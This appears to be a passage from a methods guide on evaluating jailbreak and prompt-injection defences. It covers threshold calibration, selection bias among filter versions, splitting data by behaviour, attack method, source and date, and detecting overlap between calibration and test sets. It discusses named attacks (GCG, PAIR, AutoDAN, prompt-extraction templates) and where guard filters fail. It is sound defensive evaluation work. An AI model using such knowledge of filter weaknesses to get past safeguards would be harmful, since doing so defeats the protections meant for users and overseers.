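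Yun and colleagues then tested whether a more varied calibration set would prevent the problem. They used a related score that compares each image with its unaltered original, so it is a research tool and could not be deployed as a detector. They set thresholds on 5,000 samples and averaged over twelve combinations of dataset and classifier. Thresholds set only on noisy images flagged 65.60% of cropped images and 54.25% of mirrored ones. When the calibration set included noisy, cropped and mirrored images, the thresholds flagged between 4.26% and 5.61% of each type.

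As with Dolly and ToxicChat, choosing by attack detection rate would have led to the wrong choice. Calibrating on mirrored images alone gave the highest detection rate, 97.76%, against 88.41% for the mixture, but it flagged more than 23% of cropped and noisy images. For a language filter, a varied mixture might include code, foreign languages, long documents and blunt questions about security, though the image experiments can't establish how much each of these matters.

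### Choosing among versions

A developer chooses more than thresholds. Suppose she writes 20 versions of her filter, each of which would catch exactly 80% of all attacks. She tests them all on the same 100 attacks and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score has a standard error of 4 percentage points, since √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04. The highest of 20 independent normal values is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best score will be about 87.5%. An exact binomial calculation gives 87.2%. The filter she keeps therefore scores about 7 points above its true catch rate, although it is no better than the other 19.

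Versions of one filter usually miss many of the same attacks, which reduces the inflation in the winning version's score. An easy test set raises all the scores together, so it doesn't help any version win. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Larger test sets also reduce the inflation, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of their size.

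| Versions compared | 100 attacks, independent errors | 100 attacks, correlation 0.8 | 1,000 attacks, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 points | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

These figures use the normal approximation and assume that all versions are equally good. In practice some are better than others, and the top scorer tends to be a good one. Its score is still too high on average, because it was selected partly by luck. Comparing versions on development data is therefore sensible. Kramár and colleagues did this when they picked the best of 100 seeds on validation prompts. The winner's validation score was probably too high, but they didn't use their separate test prompts to choose it.

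Two neighbouring thresholds disagree about only a few inputs, so trying many thresholds on the test attacks is like choosing among versions of a defence with highly correlated errors. Tuning one threshold this way usually distorts the test results less than choosing among 20 different filters. It can still matter when the attacks' scores cluster just below the threshold, as those of the SAA prompts did for MTK on Llama-2.

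### Repeated revisions and nested validation

Few developers write 20 versions in advance. They test one, look at what it missed, change something and test again. If each change were a blind guess, 20 rounds would inflate the score about as much as picking the best of 20 versions. A developer who reads the missed attacks can inflate it more. Suppose her first version misses 20 of the 100 test attacks. If she adds a rule for one missed attack in each round, and every rule catches only that attack, she reaches 100% after 20 rounds. The filter still catches only 80% of new attacks, so the test score is 20 points too high.

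Real fixes generalise better than that, and some of the gain will be genuine, but you can't tell how much from the score on the original 100 attacks. The same problem arises when many teams tune their defences on a public benchmark for years, even if each team is careful, because later teams build on the ideas that scored well before.

The simplest remedy is to test the final version on new attacks. If the developer can't get more, she can use 50 of her 100 attacks to choose a version and report its score on the other 50. That score is unbiased, but its standard error rises to 5.7 points, and she is less able to tell good versions from bad with only 50 attacks.

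Nested validation makes better use of a small set. She divides the 100 attacks into five groups of 20 and puts one group aside. She does the entire selection on the other 80, comparing all 20 versions and choosing a winner. Then she scores only the winner on the 20 attacks she put aside, and repeats the process with each of the other groups. If the versions need training, she has to split the 80 again so that she compares them on attacks they were not trained on. With four inner splits, this takes 400 training runs, plus five more to retrain the winners. The groups must also maintain whatever separation her claim requires.

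Each attack counts once in the final score, and no attack influenced the choice of the version it tests. In the example with 20 equally good versions, the expected score is the correct 80%. The score describes the developer's method of building filters, since each of the five rounds may choose a different version. To get a filter she can deploy, she runs the same selection once more on all 100 attacks.

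Nested validation only works for choices that a program can repeat in each round. If the developer has read all 100 attacks and written her guard prompt accordingly, every version already reflects the attacks in the outer groups, and no later split can undo that. The same happens if she dislikes the nested score and revises the filter until the score improves. She then needs attacks that neither she nor her program has used.

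### Which metrics a shared threshold set can distort

Even if a developer sets only the threshold on the evaluation data, the detection rate, false positive rate and attack success rate can all look better than they should. F1 can too, because it depends on which inputs the filter flags. On one simple image attack, the detector by Yun and colleagues caught 57.67% of altered images at a 1% false positive rate, 86.79% at 5% and 95.42% at 10%. They suggest choosing the setting with the highest product of accuracy on clean images and accuracy on attacked images, which here favours 10%. A developer who does this needs to choose the setting on development attacks and report results on different attacks.

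AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, and rescaling the scores doesn't change it if they stay in the same order. When Lan and colleagues fitted a temperature to the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, its expected calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.571. The AUC remained 0.757, and at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier missed the same 39,119 attacks as before. If they had fitted the temperature on the test examples, the overlap could have made the calibration error look too low, but it could not have improved the AUC or the number of missed attacks.

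This protection applies only to a single score rescaled as a whole. Yun and colleagues put two component scores on a common scale and then add them. Changing the scale of one component changes its weight in the sum, which can reorder the inputs and so change the AUC. Yun and colleagues were right to treat the images that set the scale as data for fitting the detector, and to use other images for the threshold.

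Many papers report the detection rate at 1% false positives using a threshold chosen on the test inputs themselves. This fairly measures how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless inputs, and with thousands of harmless inputs it inflates the detection rate only slightly. A deployed filter, however, uses a threshold set on earlier data, so its false positive rate on the same test inputs may be far from 1%.

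### When a clean split is not enough

Following all five steps removes the inflation, but it can't make a threshold or probability scale suit new kinds of data. Lan and colleagues kept their splits separate and still got poor results on the 47,611 test examples. At a 1% false-positive rate, the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 caught 0.9% and 1.2% of attacks, the language-model judge, GPT-5.5, caught 8.4%, and Jev, a commercial model trained to give well-calibrated probabilities, caught 12.5%.

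A badly transferred threshold can't explain these four rates, because Lan and colleagues read the 1% point off the test scores. The detectors ranked too many harmless inputs above the attacks. The failure to transfer is clearer in the probabilities. Even with its fitted temperature, the larger Prompt Guard 2 gave probabilities off by 57 percentage points on average. Fitting a temperature to the judge raised its calibration error slightly, from 0.221 to 0.269, although another measure of its probabilities improved.

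The mix of test data affects these numbers too. Attacks make up 88.2% of the examples, far more than in real traffic, and the calibration error depends on that share. Most of the attacks (86%) came from one dataset, BIPIA, and most of the harmless inputs (97%) came from another, PIDS-Bench. About 84% of the pairs used to calculate each AUC therefore compare an attack from one dataset with a harmless input from the other. Lan and colleagues caution against treating the pooled results as a general ranking of the models.

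Lan and colleagues also tried sending uncertain inputs to the judge for a second check. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, each system had to send the judge more than 91.8% of all inputs, and it still flagged over 40% of the harmless ones. They used the test labels to find this operating point, so they rightly present it as a description of the test, not as a threshold to deploy.

Biswas shows how much a frozen threshold's false positive rate can change on new data. He reports a rate of 1.0% for all three of his detectors, but this only restates the target, because he measured it on the same 399 harmless prompts he used to set the thresholds. For new prompts from the same source, the Beta distribution implies a mean rate of about 1.25% and a one-in-twenty chance of a rate above 2.3%. On NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, the detectors flagged 13.0%,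 19.2% and 46.0%. These rates are too high to be explained by chance in which prompts were sampled for calibration.

A threshold can make a detector look better at catching attacks because it flags too many harmless inputs. At its frozen threshold, the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 69.3% of the hijacking instructions hidden in documents, but it also flagged 14.5% of harmless documents. When Biswas reset the threshold to allow 1% false alarms on those harmless documents, the detector missed 96.0% of the instructions. With thresholds from two other sources of harmless prompts, it missed all the instructions. Biswas acknowledges that the source he used for his main results was the most favourable of the four he tried.

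For that detector, the scores of attacks and harmless documents overlap so much (AUC 0.625) that no threshold would do well. A language model that Biswas used as a judge missed 80.5% of the hijacking instructions, although its AUC on them was 0.909. Its frozen threshold flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, a tenth of his target, so the threshold could have been lower. Biswas concludes that the judge needs only a better threshold, while the other detectors need better training. The AUC alone doesn't prove that a better threshold would be enough for the judge, as MTK's results on SAA showed. A developer can check by resetting the threshold on harmless documents from the new source and counting how many hijacking instructions in the development set the judge then catches.

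## Splitting prompts, behaviours, attack methods and sources

A developer who sets attacks aside for testing has to decide what makes one attack different from another. Two prompts with almost no words in common can ask for the same thing, and two unrelated requests can use the same jailbreak. She can split her attacks by prompt, behaviour, attack family, source or date of collection, but each choice removes only some kinds of overlap between the calibration and test data.

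| Unit | Overlap it removes | Overlap it leaves | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Identical prompts, and near-duplicates if she looks for them | Behaviours, families and sources | The defence stops more attacks from the same pool |
| Behaviour | Different wordings of one harmful goal | Templates and methods | It stops known methods used for new goals |
| Attack family | Templates and methods | Behaviours | It stops new methods |
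| Source | The habits of one group of authors, and often their behaviours and templates | Anything that one dataset copied from another | It stops attacks that somebody else collected |
| Date | Attacks that first appeared after the cutoff | Old attacks still in use | It would have stopped the attacks that came next |

The table lists the splits roughly from weakest to strictest, but a stricter split doesn't automatically include the weaker ones. For example, holding out an attack method can leave every behaviour in both the calibration and test data.

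### Four ways to split 600 prompts

Suppose the developer attacks each of 100 behaviours with the same 6 methods, which gives 600 prompts. She shuffles them and puts 300 in each half. Each test prompt shares its behaviour with five other prompts. The probability that all five are also in the test half is 299/599 × 298/598 × 297/597 × 296/596 × 295/595, or about 3%. On average, then, about 97% of test prompts have a behaviour that also occurs in the calibration half.

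| Split | Calibration prompts | Test prompts | Test prompts with a calibration behaviour | Test prompts with a calibration method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By prompt, at random | 300 | 300 | about 291 | 300 |
| By behaviour, 50 and 50 | 300 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| By method, 3 and 3 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| By both at once | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting by both behaviour and attack method leaves 300 prompts in neither set, because each pairs a calibration behaviour with a test method or a test behaviour with a calibration method. The developer must keep these out of calibration, but she can still score them as two extra test sets of 150 prompts each. Comparing the two scores shows whether the filter has more trouble with new behaviours or with new methods.

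An uneven split leaves much less to test on. If she calibrates on 80 behaviours and 5 methods, she has 400 calibration prompts but only 20 prompts that are new in both respects. She can make up for this by rotating which behaviours and method she holds out. Five groups of 20 behaviours and six methods give 30 combinations, so she builds 30 filters, each calibrated without one group and one method. Each of the 600 prompts then gets one score, from the filter calibrated without its behaviour or its method.

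Even the weakest split can fail if the calibration and test sets are drawn independently, because the same attacks can land in both. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) drew 99 attacks to optimise a defence and, independently, 550 for a transfer test, and 30 attacks ended up in both. Excluding them changed no transfer result. They made up only 5.5% of the test set, so they could not have moved an attack success rate by more than about 5.5 points. Drawing the test set from the attacks left after the first draw avoids the overlap and takes no extra work.

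### New behaviours

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) divided the 510 harmful behaviours in *HarmBench* into 100 for validation and 410 for testing. They sampled within categories so that the two sets would be similar. The validation set has 40 standard requests, 20 with a supporting text, 20 for copyrighted material and 20 that include an image. They knew of only one earlier benchmark for automated attacks with a fixed split between validation and test behaviours.

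The rules set by Mazeika and colleagues forbid tuning an attack or a defence on the test behaviours or on behaviours with the same meaning. Without the second condition, a developer could train on a rewording of every test request. Such rewordings are common. When they merged different phrasings of the same request in AdvBench, an older dataset, they counted only 58 distinct behaviours.

In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how much it matters whether a defence has been trained on the test behaviours. They randomly chose 100 of HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours and trained models to unlearn the harmful answers, which means making those answers very improbable. They then attacked the models with those 100 questions and with the other 100. The training data contained no jailbreaks, so the attack methods were new in both tests.

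The table gives attack success rates for one of their defences, Safe Unlearning, and for the same models without it. The PAIR attack uses a language model to rewrite a prompt repeatedly, GCG adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt, and AutoDAN evolves handwritten jailbreaks.

| Model and attack | No defence, trained questions | No defence, held-out questions | Defence, trained questions | Defence, held-out questions |
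|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, PAIR | 74% | 73% | 17% | 26% |
| Mistral, GCG | 83% | 87% | 2% | 5% |
| Mistral, AutoDAN | 95% | 94% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama, PAIR | 67% | 80% | 14% | 15% |
| Llama, GCG | 55% | 73% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama, AutoDAN | 85% | 91% | 3% | 1% |

The defence did nearly as well on questions it was not trained on. The largest gap, 9 points for PAIR on Mistral, is about one and a half standard errors with 100 questions on each side, so chance could explain it. Interpreting such gaps requires the columns without a defence. GCG succeeded against undefended Llama 18 points more often on the held-out questions, so those questions were already harder to defend, and a gap of that size after training would not have been evidence that results on the training questions were inflated.

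This split is sound, but it differs from HarmBench's official split. A random draw from the 200 standard behaviours takes most of its questions from the official test part, so nobody could fairly score the resulting models on it. Anyone comparing defences across papers has to check which split each paper used.

### New attack methods

Splitting by behaviour usually leaves every attack method in both the calibration and test data. In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a guard that consults a store of notes on attack strategies, each listing when to block a request and when to allow a similar harmless one. They filled the store using 80 HarmBench behaviours and tested on 320 others. For AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, they used 32 to fill the store and 176 to test. They applied the same six attack methods to both parts and froze the store before the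 main tests, so their main results measure how the guard handles known methods applied to new behaviours.

They also ran a test in which they filled the store from one attack method at a time. They scored the guard with F1, which here combines the share of harmful prompts refused with the share of harmless ones allowed. On HarmBench, F1 averaged 92.8% when the test attacks used the same method as the store and 80.8% when they used a different one. On AgentHarm, the figures were 79.0% and 69.5%. The behaviours were new in every case, so the drops of 12 and 9.5 points come from the change of method.

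Mazeika and colleagues trained a model on prompts that the GCG attack kept updating. GCG then succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 30% to 32% against two Llama 2 models that had been among the hardest to attack. The training helped less against methods unlike GCG, such as PAIR.

Holding out behaviours and methods at the same time shows which one a defence depends on. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, built detectors for attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. They paired 212 sets of instructions with templates from a pool of 83 attacks, and reserved 30% of the instructions and 30% of the templates for testing. One simple detector read the probabilities that the model assigned to the last 20 tokens of the input. On Llama-3.1-8B it had these AUCs:

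| | Known attack templates | New attack templates |
|---|---|---|
| Known instructions | 0.954 | 0.611 |
| New instructions | 0.961 | 0.624 |

A test that held out only the instructions would have given an AUC of 0.961 for a detector that hardly works on new attacks. The last 20 tokens probably contain much of the template's wording, which would explain why the detector failed when the templates changed. The proposed detector adds a sentence stating that the model will reveal its instructions, and uses the probabilities of that sentence instead. Its AUC was between 0.975 and 0.989 in all four cells.

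Other detectors fail in the opposite way. One used the opening words of the protected text. On Qwen3-235B, with retrieved documents in place of instructions, its AUC fell from 0.774 to 0.512 on new documents, but only to 0.654 on new attacks. Developers who don't know which part of the input their defence relies on should therefore hold out both protected texts and attacks.

Splitting by attack method also requires a rule for what counts as one method. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by the mechanism that gets round the safety controls. It uses three levels, called family, category and leaf, with fixed rules so the same attack always gets the same label. Holding out a leaf is a much easier test than holding out a family, because neighbouring leaves remain in the calibration data. The benchmark's attack set is secret, which stops developers from tuning on it.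 However, MLCommons takes all its attacks from published work, so a defence trained on published jailbreaks has probably been trained on many of the same methods.

Splitting by attack method alone is sometimes too coarse, so Qian and colleagues counted each combination of method and target model as a separate source. To repeat the split without tuning on it, they recalculated the threshold by the same rule for a second division of the data and left the detector's design and other settings unchanged.

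### New sources and later dates

The same people or the same language model wrote the attacks in a dataset, often from the same instructions, so the attacks can be alike in ways their labels don't record. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) collected jailbreak tactics from real chat logs, used language models to combine them into new attacks, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to refuse those attacks. The attack success rate was 1.7% on 2,000 held-out prompts made in the same way, but 14.0% on DAN, a separate collection of jailbreaks written by people.

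The difficulty of the DAN prompts doesn't explain this gap. A model trained without the safety data answered 71.0% of the held-out prompts and 66.0% of the DAN prompts, so DAN was, if anything, slightly easier to defend against. The 1.7% is a good estimate for attacks made by that process but a poor one for jailbreaks in general. Leave-one-dataset-out testing, which Fomin used for his probes, repeats this check for every source.

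Datasets with different names can contain similar requests, because researchers base some datasets on earlier ones. Mazeika and colleagues modelled HarmBench's standard behaviours on existing datasets, including AdvBench. For a filter calibrated on AdvBench and tested on HarmBench, the two sets of data come from different sources, but many of the test requests may be close to ones used in calibration.

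A source can also be smaller than a dataset. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses network traffic recorded in sessions, and its main experiments put each session of attack traffic entirely in training or entirely in testing. A comparison experiment splits individual connections at random to measure how much sharing sessions between training and testing inflates the scores. For jailbreaks, the equivalent of a session might be one conversation or one red-teamer's work, since a person who finds a trick tends to use it again.

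A split by date most closely resembles deployment. The developer calibrates on everything that existed before a cutoff and tests on what appeared afterwards. Old jailbreaks that people still use will turn up in the test set. She should keep them to measure how the filter would have done on real traffic, but remove them to measure how it does on new attacks only. She needs the date when each attack first appeared, because a dataset released this year may consist of prompts from two years ago. The cutoff also has to apply to the whole defence, including any ready-made classifier inside it.

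Some defences keep learning while they are in use, so no single cutoff fits them. Choi and colleagues tested theirs on a stream of attacks made by a method missing from its initial store. The guard classified each prompt before it could learn from it, and no behaviour occurred twice. F1 clearly rose on 11 of the 12 streams. This is a fair test of learning during use, even though the guard had processed many attacks made by the "new" method by the end. The result with learning switched off is the one to quote for the first day of an attack. For PAP, which rewrites requests using persuasion techniques, that result was 69.0% on HarmBench, compared with 82.4% at the end of the stream.

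### Keeping related examples together

Once the developer has chosen her units, she can make the split with a short algorithm:

1. Label every example with its behaviour, template, source and date, and list the pairs of near-duplicates.
2. Decide which of these labels the claim requires to be different in calibration and testing.
3. Link any two examples that share one of those labels or are near-duplicates.
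4. Start from one example, add everything linked to it, then everything linked to those, and continue until nothing new turns up. This is one group. Repeat with the remaining examples until every example belongs to a group.
5. Assign whole groups to calibration or testing at random, within categories if the mix matters, until each side has roughly the intended size.
6. Check that no link runs from one side to the other.

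The fourth step catches indirect connections. If prompts A and B share a behaviour and B is a near-duplicate of C, all three belong together, even if A and C have nothing obvious in common. Harmless examples need links too. Choi and colleagues paired each harmful HarmBench request with a harmless one on a similar topic, and such pairs should stay on the same side of the split.

It is easier to split the behaviours before generating any attacks, as Choi and colleagues did. Every variant then stays on the same side of the split as the behaviour it came from. If the developer generates the variants first and loses track of their origins, she has to search for near-duplicates to work out which variants are related, which is less reliable.

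The algorithm fails when there are too many links. In the example with 600 prompts, linking by both behaviour and method joins everything into one group, because every behaviour occurs with every method. The developer then has to use the crossed split described earlier and keep the mixed prompts out of calibration. Real jailbreaks have the same problem. The chat logs in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* contained 16,854 jailbreak prompts with more than six tactics each on average, so linking every pair that shares a tactic would probably join nearly all of them. The developer can instead choose one tactic, test on the prompts that use it and calibrate only on prompts that don't.

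### What related prompts cost in precision

Prompts for the same behaviour tend to succeed or fail together, so six of them provide less information than six unrelated prompts. Let v be the variance of one outcome, m the number of prompts per behaviour and r the correlation between two outcomes for the same behaviour. The sum of the m outcomes contains m variances of size v and m(m − 1) covariances of size rv. Its variance is therefore

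mv[1 + (m − 1)r],

compared with mv if the outcomes were independent. To get the effective sample size, the developer divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)r.

Suppose she tests on 80 behaviours with 6 prompts each, and r is 0.5. The divisor is 3.5, so her 480 prompts count as about 137 independent ones. At a detection rate of 80%, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points instead of 1.8. Adding more prompts for the same behaviours hardly helps, because the effective size can't exceed 80/0.5, or 160. If she used 480 behaviours with one prompt each, all 480 prompts would count as independent.

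She can estimate r from her own results. If the filter misses 20% of prompts overall, but 60% of prompts when it has missed another prompt for the same behaviour, it misses both prompts in a same-behaviour pair 12% of the time. If outcomes were independent, it would miss both 4% of the time. The correlation r is therefore (0.12 − 0.04)/(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5. If the behaviours have different numbers of prompts, it is simpler to resample whole behaviours and see how much the detection rate varies.

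This also makes the result less precise when the data is split by behaviour. With r at 0.5, the 300 test prompts in the earlier example count as about 86 independent prompts after a split by behaviour. After a random split they count as about 133, because they are spread over nearly all 100 behaviours. The random split gives a more precise result, but it measures performance on familiar behaviours.

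For a claim about new methods, prompts are grouped by the method that made them, and the effective sample size falls much further. If the same 480 prompts come from 6 methods, with 80 from each, even a correlation of 0.1 within each method reduces the effective size to about 54. At that correlation, adding more prompts from those six methods cannot raise it above 60. In the experiment by Zhang, Dong and colleagues, the strictest cell has 3,072 examples, but its attacks come from at most about 25 templates, so the difference between 0.611 and 0.624 is too small to interpret.

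### Data for developing the attack

A researcher who tries 20 versions of an attack on the evaluation requests and reports the best one overstates its success, for the same reason that a developer overstates the best of 20 filters chosen this way. Researchers therefore need a separate set of requests for developing attacks. With 100 behaviours, they might use 40 to calibrate the defence, 20 to develop the attack and 40 to test the defence against the attack.

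*WILDTEAMING at Scale* follows this practice for an attack method. The researchers used HarmBench's validation behaviours to test two filters that remove weak attack candidates. The filters left the success rate at 95.1% but cut the average number of attempts from 3.64 to 2.46. The researchers then reported their main results on 159 test behaviours.

HarmBench has no separate split for attackers, so developers of attacks and defences both use the same 100 validation behaviours. A defence may then be tested against an attack that was developed on the same requests the defence was trained to refuse. This overlap probably has little effect when the test behaviours are new to both, but a third split, reserved for attackers, would remove the doubt.

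The judge that scores an attack also needs to be separate from any judge the attack uses. Some attacks consult a judge after every attempt and continue until it marks one as successful. If the same judge computes the final score, the attack can raise its score by finding answers that the judge wrongly marks as harmful. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the original evaluations of PAIR and of TAP, a related attack, had this flaw. They therefore provide a second classifier for development, trained from a different base model on half as much data. It agrees with human labels 88.6% of the time, compared with 93.2% for the test classifier. The separation is only partial, because the development classifier also made 26 of the test classifier's 41 errors.

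Tuning an attack on the evaluation requests is legitimate when a real attacker could do the same. GCG may therefore optimise a new string for each evaluation request, provided the report gives the number of attempts and the level of access to the model. GCG can also optimise one string for many requests, but any claim that the string works on other requests must be tested on requests not used in the optimisation.

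The same distinction applies to settings. Anything the attack program does on its own when it gets a new request is part of the attack. If the researcher adjusts the settings by hand for each behaviour, Mazeika and colleagues no longer count the method as automated. The result can still be a fair measure of what a skilled person achieves with the tool, since a determined person might do the same, but it doesn't estimate how well the program would do unattended.

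These restrictions don't apply to someone who only wants to show that a defence can be broken, because one harmful answer proves that, however long the attacker worked on the request.

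## Finding overlap in existing data and correcting the score

Many developers cannot plan a split because the data already exist. They calibrate on one public dataset, test on another, and often start from a guard model that somebody else trained. They have to search for overlap and estimate how much it changed the score. The table lists the checks in the order to run them.

| Check | Finds | Misses |
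|---|---|---|
| Trace where each dataset came from | Material that one dataset took from another, even if reworded | Undocumented copying |
| Match whole texts after normalization | Copies that differ only in capitals, punctuation or spacing | Copies with a single changed word |
| Match sequences of words | Partial copies and shared templates | Paraphrases, translations and encoded text |
| Compare embeddings | Paraphrases, and translations if the embedding model handles both languages | One request inside two long, different templates |
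| Match behaviours and templates | The same goal or method in different words | Wrong labels, and choices that developers made after seeing test results |

### Tracing the sources

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains 100 harmful behaviours for testing attacks and defences. Of these, 18 come from AdvBench, 27 come from HarmBench and the competition that preceded it, and 55 are new. If a developer calibrates a filter on AdvBench and tests it on JailbreakBench, 18 of the 100 test behaviours come from the calibration dataset, so the test is not clean. If the developer also calibrates on HarmBench, the number could be as high as 45.

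The developer can easily drop the 18 behaviours or score them separately because every row of JailbreakBench lists its source. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, likewise removed 25 of the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, because those 25 came from AdvBench, which they were already using.

Tracing sources can also reveal mistakes within a project. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, trained a content filter for Polish on a mixture of public datasets. When they later audited possible benchmarks, they found 899 of the 900 prompts from one of them, PL-Guard, in their training data and had to exclude that benchmark.

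### Matching text

Before comparing texts, the developer should normalize them so that trivial differences don't hide a copy. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, describes an audit of about 6 million training and validation examples. The researchers converted everything to lower case, removed punctuation and the standard wording around each prompt, and found no exact copies of test items. This is only weak evidence of separation, because the check would miss a copy with one word changed.

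They then looked for shared 13-grams, which are sequences of 13 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words). *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) describes the same two checks for a guard model that handles text and images, plus a search for identical images.

Whether a check finds overlap can depend on the length of the sequence it matches. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) reports that the overlap between a guard model's training data and two agent benchmarks fell sharply as this length increased from 1 to 13, and was 0% at lengths 10 and 13. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) compared methods for detecting overlap on 13 benchmarks and seven models, and found that lengths above 8 missed overlap associated with higher scores.

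Long sequences work especially badly for harmful requests, which tend to be short. One JailbreakBench request, for a phishing email, has 14 words, so it contains only two 13-word sequences. Changing any of the middle 12 words alters both. The request also contains seven 8-word sequences, and changing one word alters all of them only if it is the seventh or eighth word.

Short sequences produce false matches. *SRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, reports three 8-token matches between its training data and a mathematics benchmark. The researchers read the matches and found that they were common phrases such as "find the value of x such that".

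Short sequences worked less well for Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), who built a guard model for Russian and English in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. Matching on four characters removed 92% to 96% of their candidate training examples, so they switched to sequences of three words. They also tested the search by putting evaluation prompts back into the training data. It found 100% of each prompt's sequences, and at least 70% after they had cut a fifth of the text. A developer can run the same test with paraphrases to learn what her search misses.

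Comparing every pair of texts is slow for large datasets, so many developers use MinHash. It uses a hash function to turn each word sequence in a text into a number, then keeps the smallest number. Every distinct sequence in two texts is equally likely to give the smallest number overall, and the texts' minimums match only if both contain that sequence. The probability of a match therefore equals the share of their distinct sequences that appear in both. Repeating this with 100 hash functions estimates that share with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points.

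MinHash scores can be misleading when prompts contain long templates. Suppose a 12-word request follows a 200-word jailbreak template. The request has 10 three-word sequences and the whole prompt has 210. The two share less than 5% of their sequences, even though the prompt contains the entire request. Two unrelated requests in the same template share 198 of 222 sequences, or 89%. The developer should therefore remove known templates and compare the requests separately.

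### Comparing meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text's meaning. The embeddings of two texts with similar meanings usually have a cosine similarity close to 1. *StepGuard* (2026), which describes a guard for AI agents, uses embeddings to find the closest training example to each test example. The researchers compared user instructions and tool descriptions separately and found more similarity when they included the tools. Separate comparisons help a developer see which part of her data overlaps.

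There is no standard similarity cut-off for calling two prompts near-duplicates. Golchin and Wetter measured similarity within AdvBench and HarmBench, and used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for comparison. At a cut-off of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts had a near-duplicate in the same dataset. At 0.99, over 11% did. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of a GSM8K sample of the same size.

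Splitting AdvBench randomly in half would therefore leave at least 22% of the test prompts with a near-duplicate in the calibration half, even at the strict cut-off of 0.95. HarmBench is much less repetitive. At a cut-off of 0.85, 16% of its 200 standard prompts had a near-duplicate, compared with 3.5% of an equally large GSM8K sample. Golchin and Wetter kept all 200 prompts at 0.9.

With a cut-off of 0.9, they kept 207 AdvBench prompts, one from each group of near-duplicates. Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviours, so this cut-off seems to leave many rewordings in place. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that several dozen AdvBench entries amount to requests for help building a bomb.

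The developer has to check her cut-off by reading some of the pairs. She can sort them by similarity, read about 30 from each band (0.70 to 0.75, 0.75 to 0.80 and so on), and set the cut-off so that few pairs below it share a behaviour. She needs to repeat this if she changes the embedding model.

Reading the matches also catches false ones. JailbreakBench pairs a request to plan a fake charity with a harmless request to describe businesses that have used charitable donations illegally. An embedding model may give the two requests a high similarity score, but a filter should treat them differently. Oblakov and colleagues dropped a strict rule for near matches because it removed too many harmless examples that they had deliberately paired with harmful ones.

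### Matching behaviours and templates

Translation can hide almost all overlap from a text search. Oblakov and colleagues found that at least 27.1% of a Russian prompt-injection test set overlapped their training data. Their search found only 0.07% overlap for the English version, which contains translations of the same items. They rightly don't treat the lower figure as evidence that the English prompts are new to the model.

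To find this kind of overlap, the developer has to decode any encoded text, translate everything into one language and separate each request from its template. She then labels each example's behaviour and template and compares the labels across datasets. Once she has found related examples, she can group them before making a new split, as described earlier.

Even this won't reveal test data that influenced the developers' choices; only a record of how they made those choices can. Górski and colleagues found none of the 520 prompts of another Polish benchmark, Gadzi Język, in their training data. But they picked their base model by its score on that benchmark, wrote synthetic training prompts in the benchmark's style, and selected their final model on it. Gadzi Język is therefore calibration data in the broad sense. Górski and colleagues disclose the selection and warn that it biases their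 results.

### How much the overlap added

Suppose a share o of the test set overlaps with the calibration data. The defence scores s on that part and u on the rest, so the reported score is

R = os + (1 − o)u.

Subtracting u from both sides gives

R − u = o(s − u).

If 18% of the test prompts overlap and a filter catches all of those but only 70% of the others, the reported detection rate is 75.4%. That is 5.4 percentage points above the rate on the prompts that don't overlap. The same calculation works for any rate averaged over examples, including false positive rates and attack success rates. F1 and AUC are not simple averages, so the developer has to recalculate them on the examples that don't overlap.

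An evaluator who knows what fraction of the test prompts overlap with the calibration data, but not which ones, can still calculate the largest possible gap between the reported detection rate, R, and the rate on prompts that don't overlap, u. The detection rate on overlapping prompts can't exceed 100%, so R − u is at most o(1 − R)/(1 − o), where o is the overlapping fraction. With an overlap of 18% and a reported detection rate of 90%, the gap is at most 2.2 percentage points.

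Singh and colleagues call R − u the "estimated performance gain" and point out that it shows only a correlation. The overlapping prompts may simply be easier. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy test items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard ones and fewer people copy them.

To separate the two effects, let s₀ be the score the defence would have got on the overlapping prompts if they had played no part in setting it. Then

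o(s − u) = o(s − s₀) + o(s₀ − u).

The first term on the right is the inflation, and the second comes from the difference in difficulty. In the example, if the filter would have caught 85% of the overlapping prompts anyway, each term is 2.7 points. The developer can calculate o(s − u) from her results, but she needs another experiment to find s₀.

A large overlap sometimes makes no measurable difference. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that 52% of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, resembled material in Llama 3's training data, with virtually no effect on the score. If the search missed some overlap, though, u is too high and the gap looks too small.

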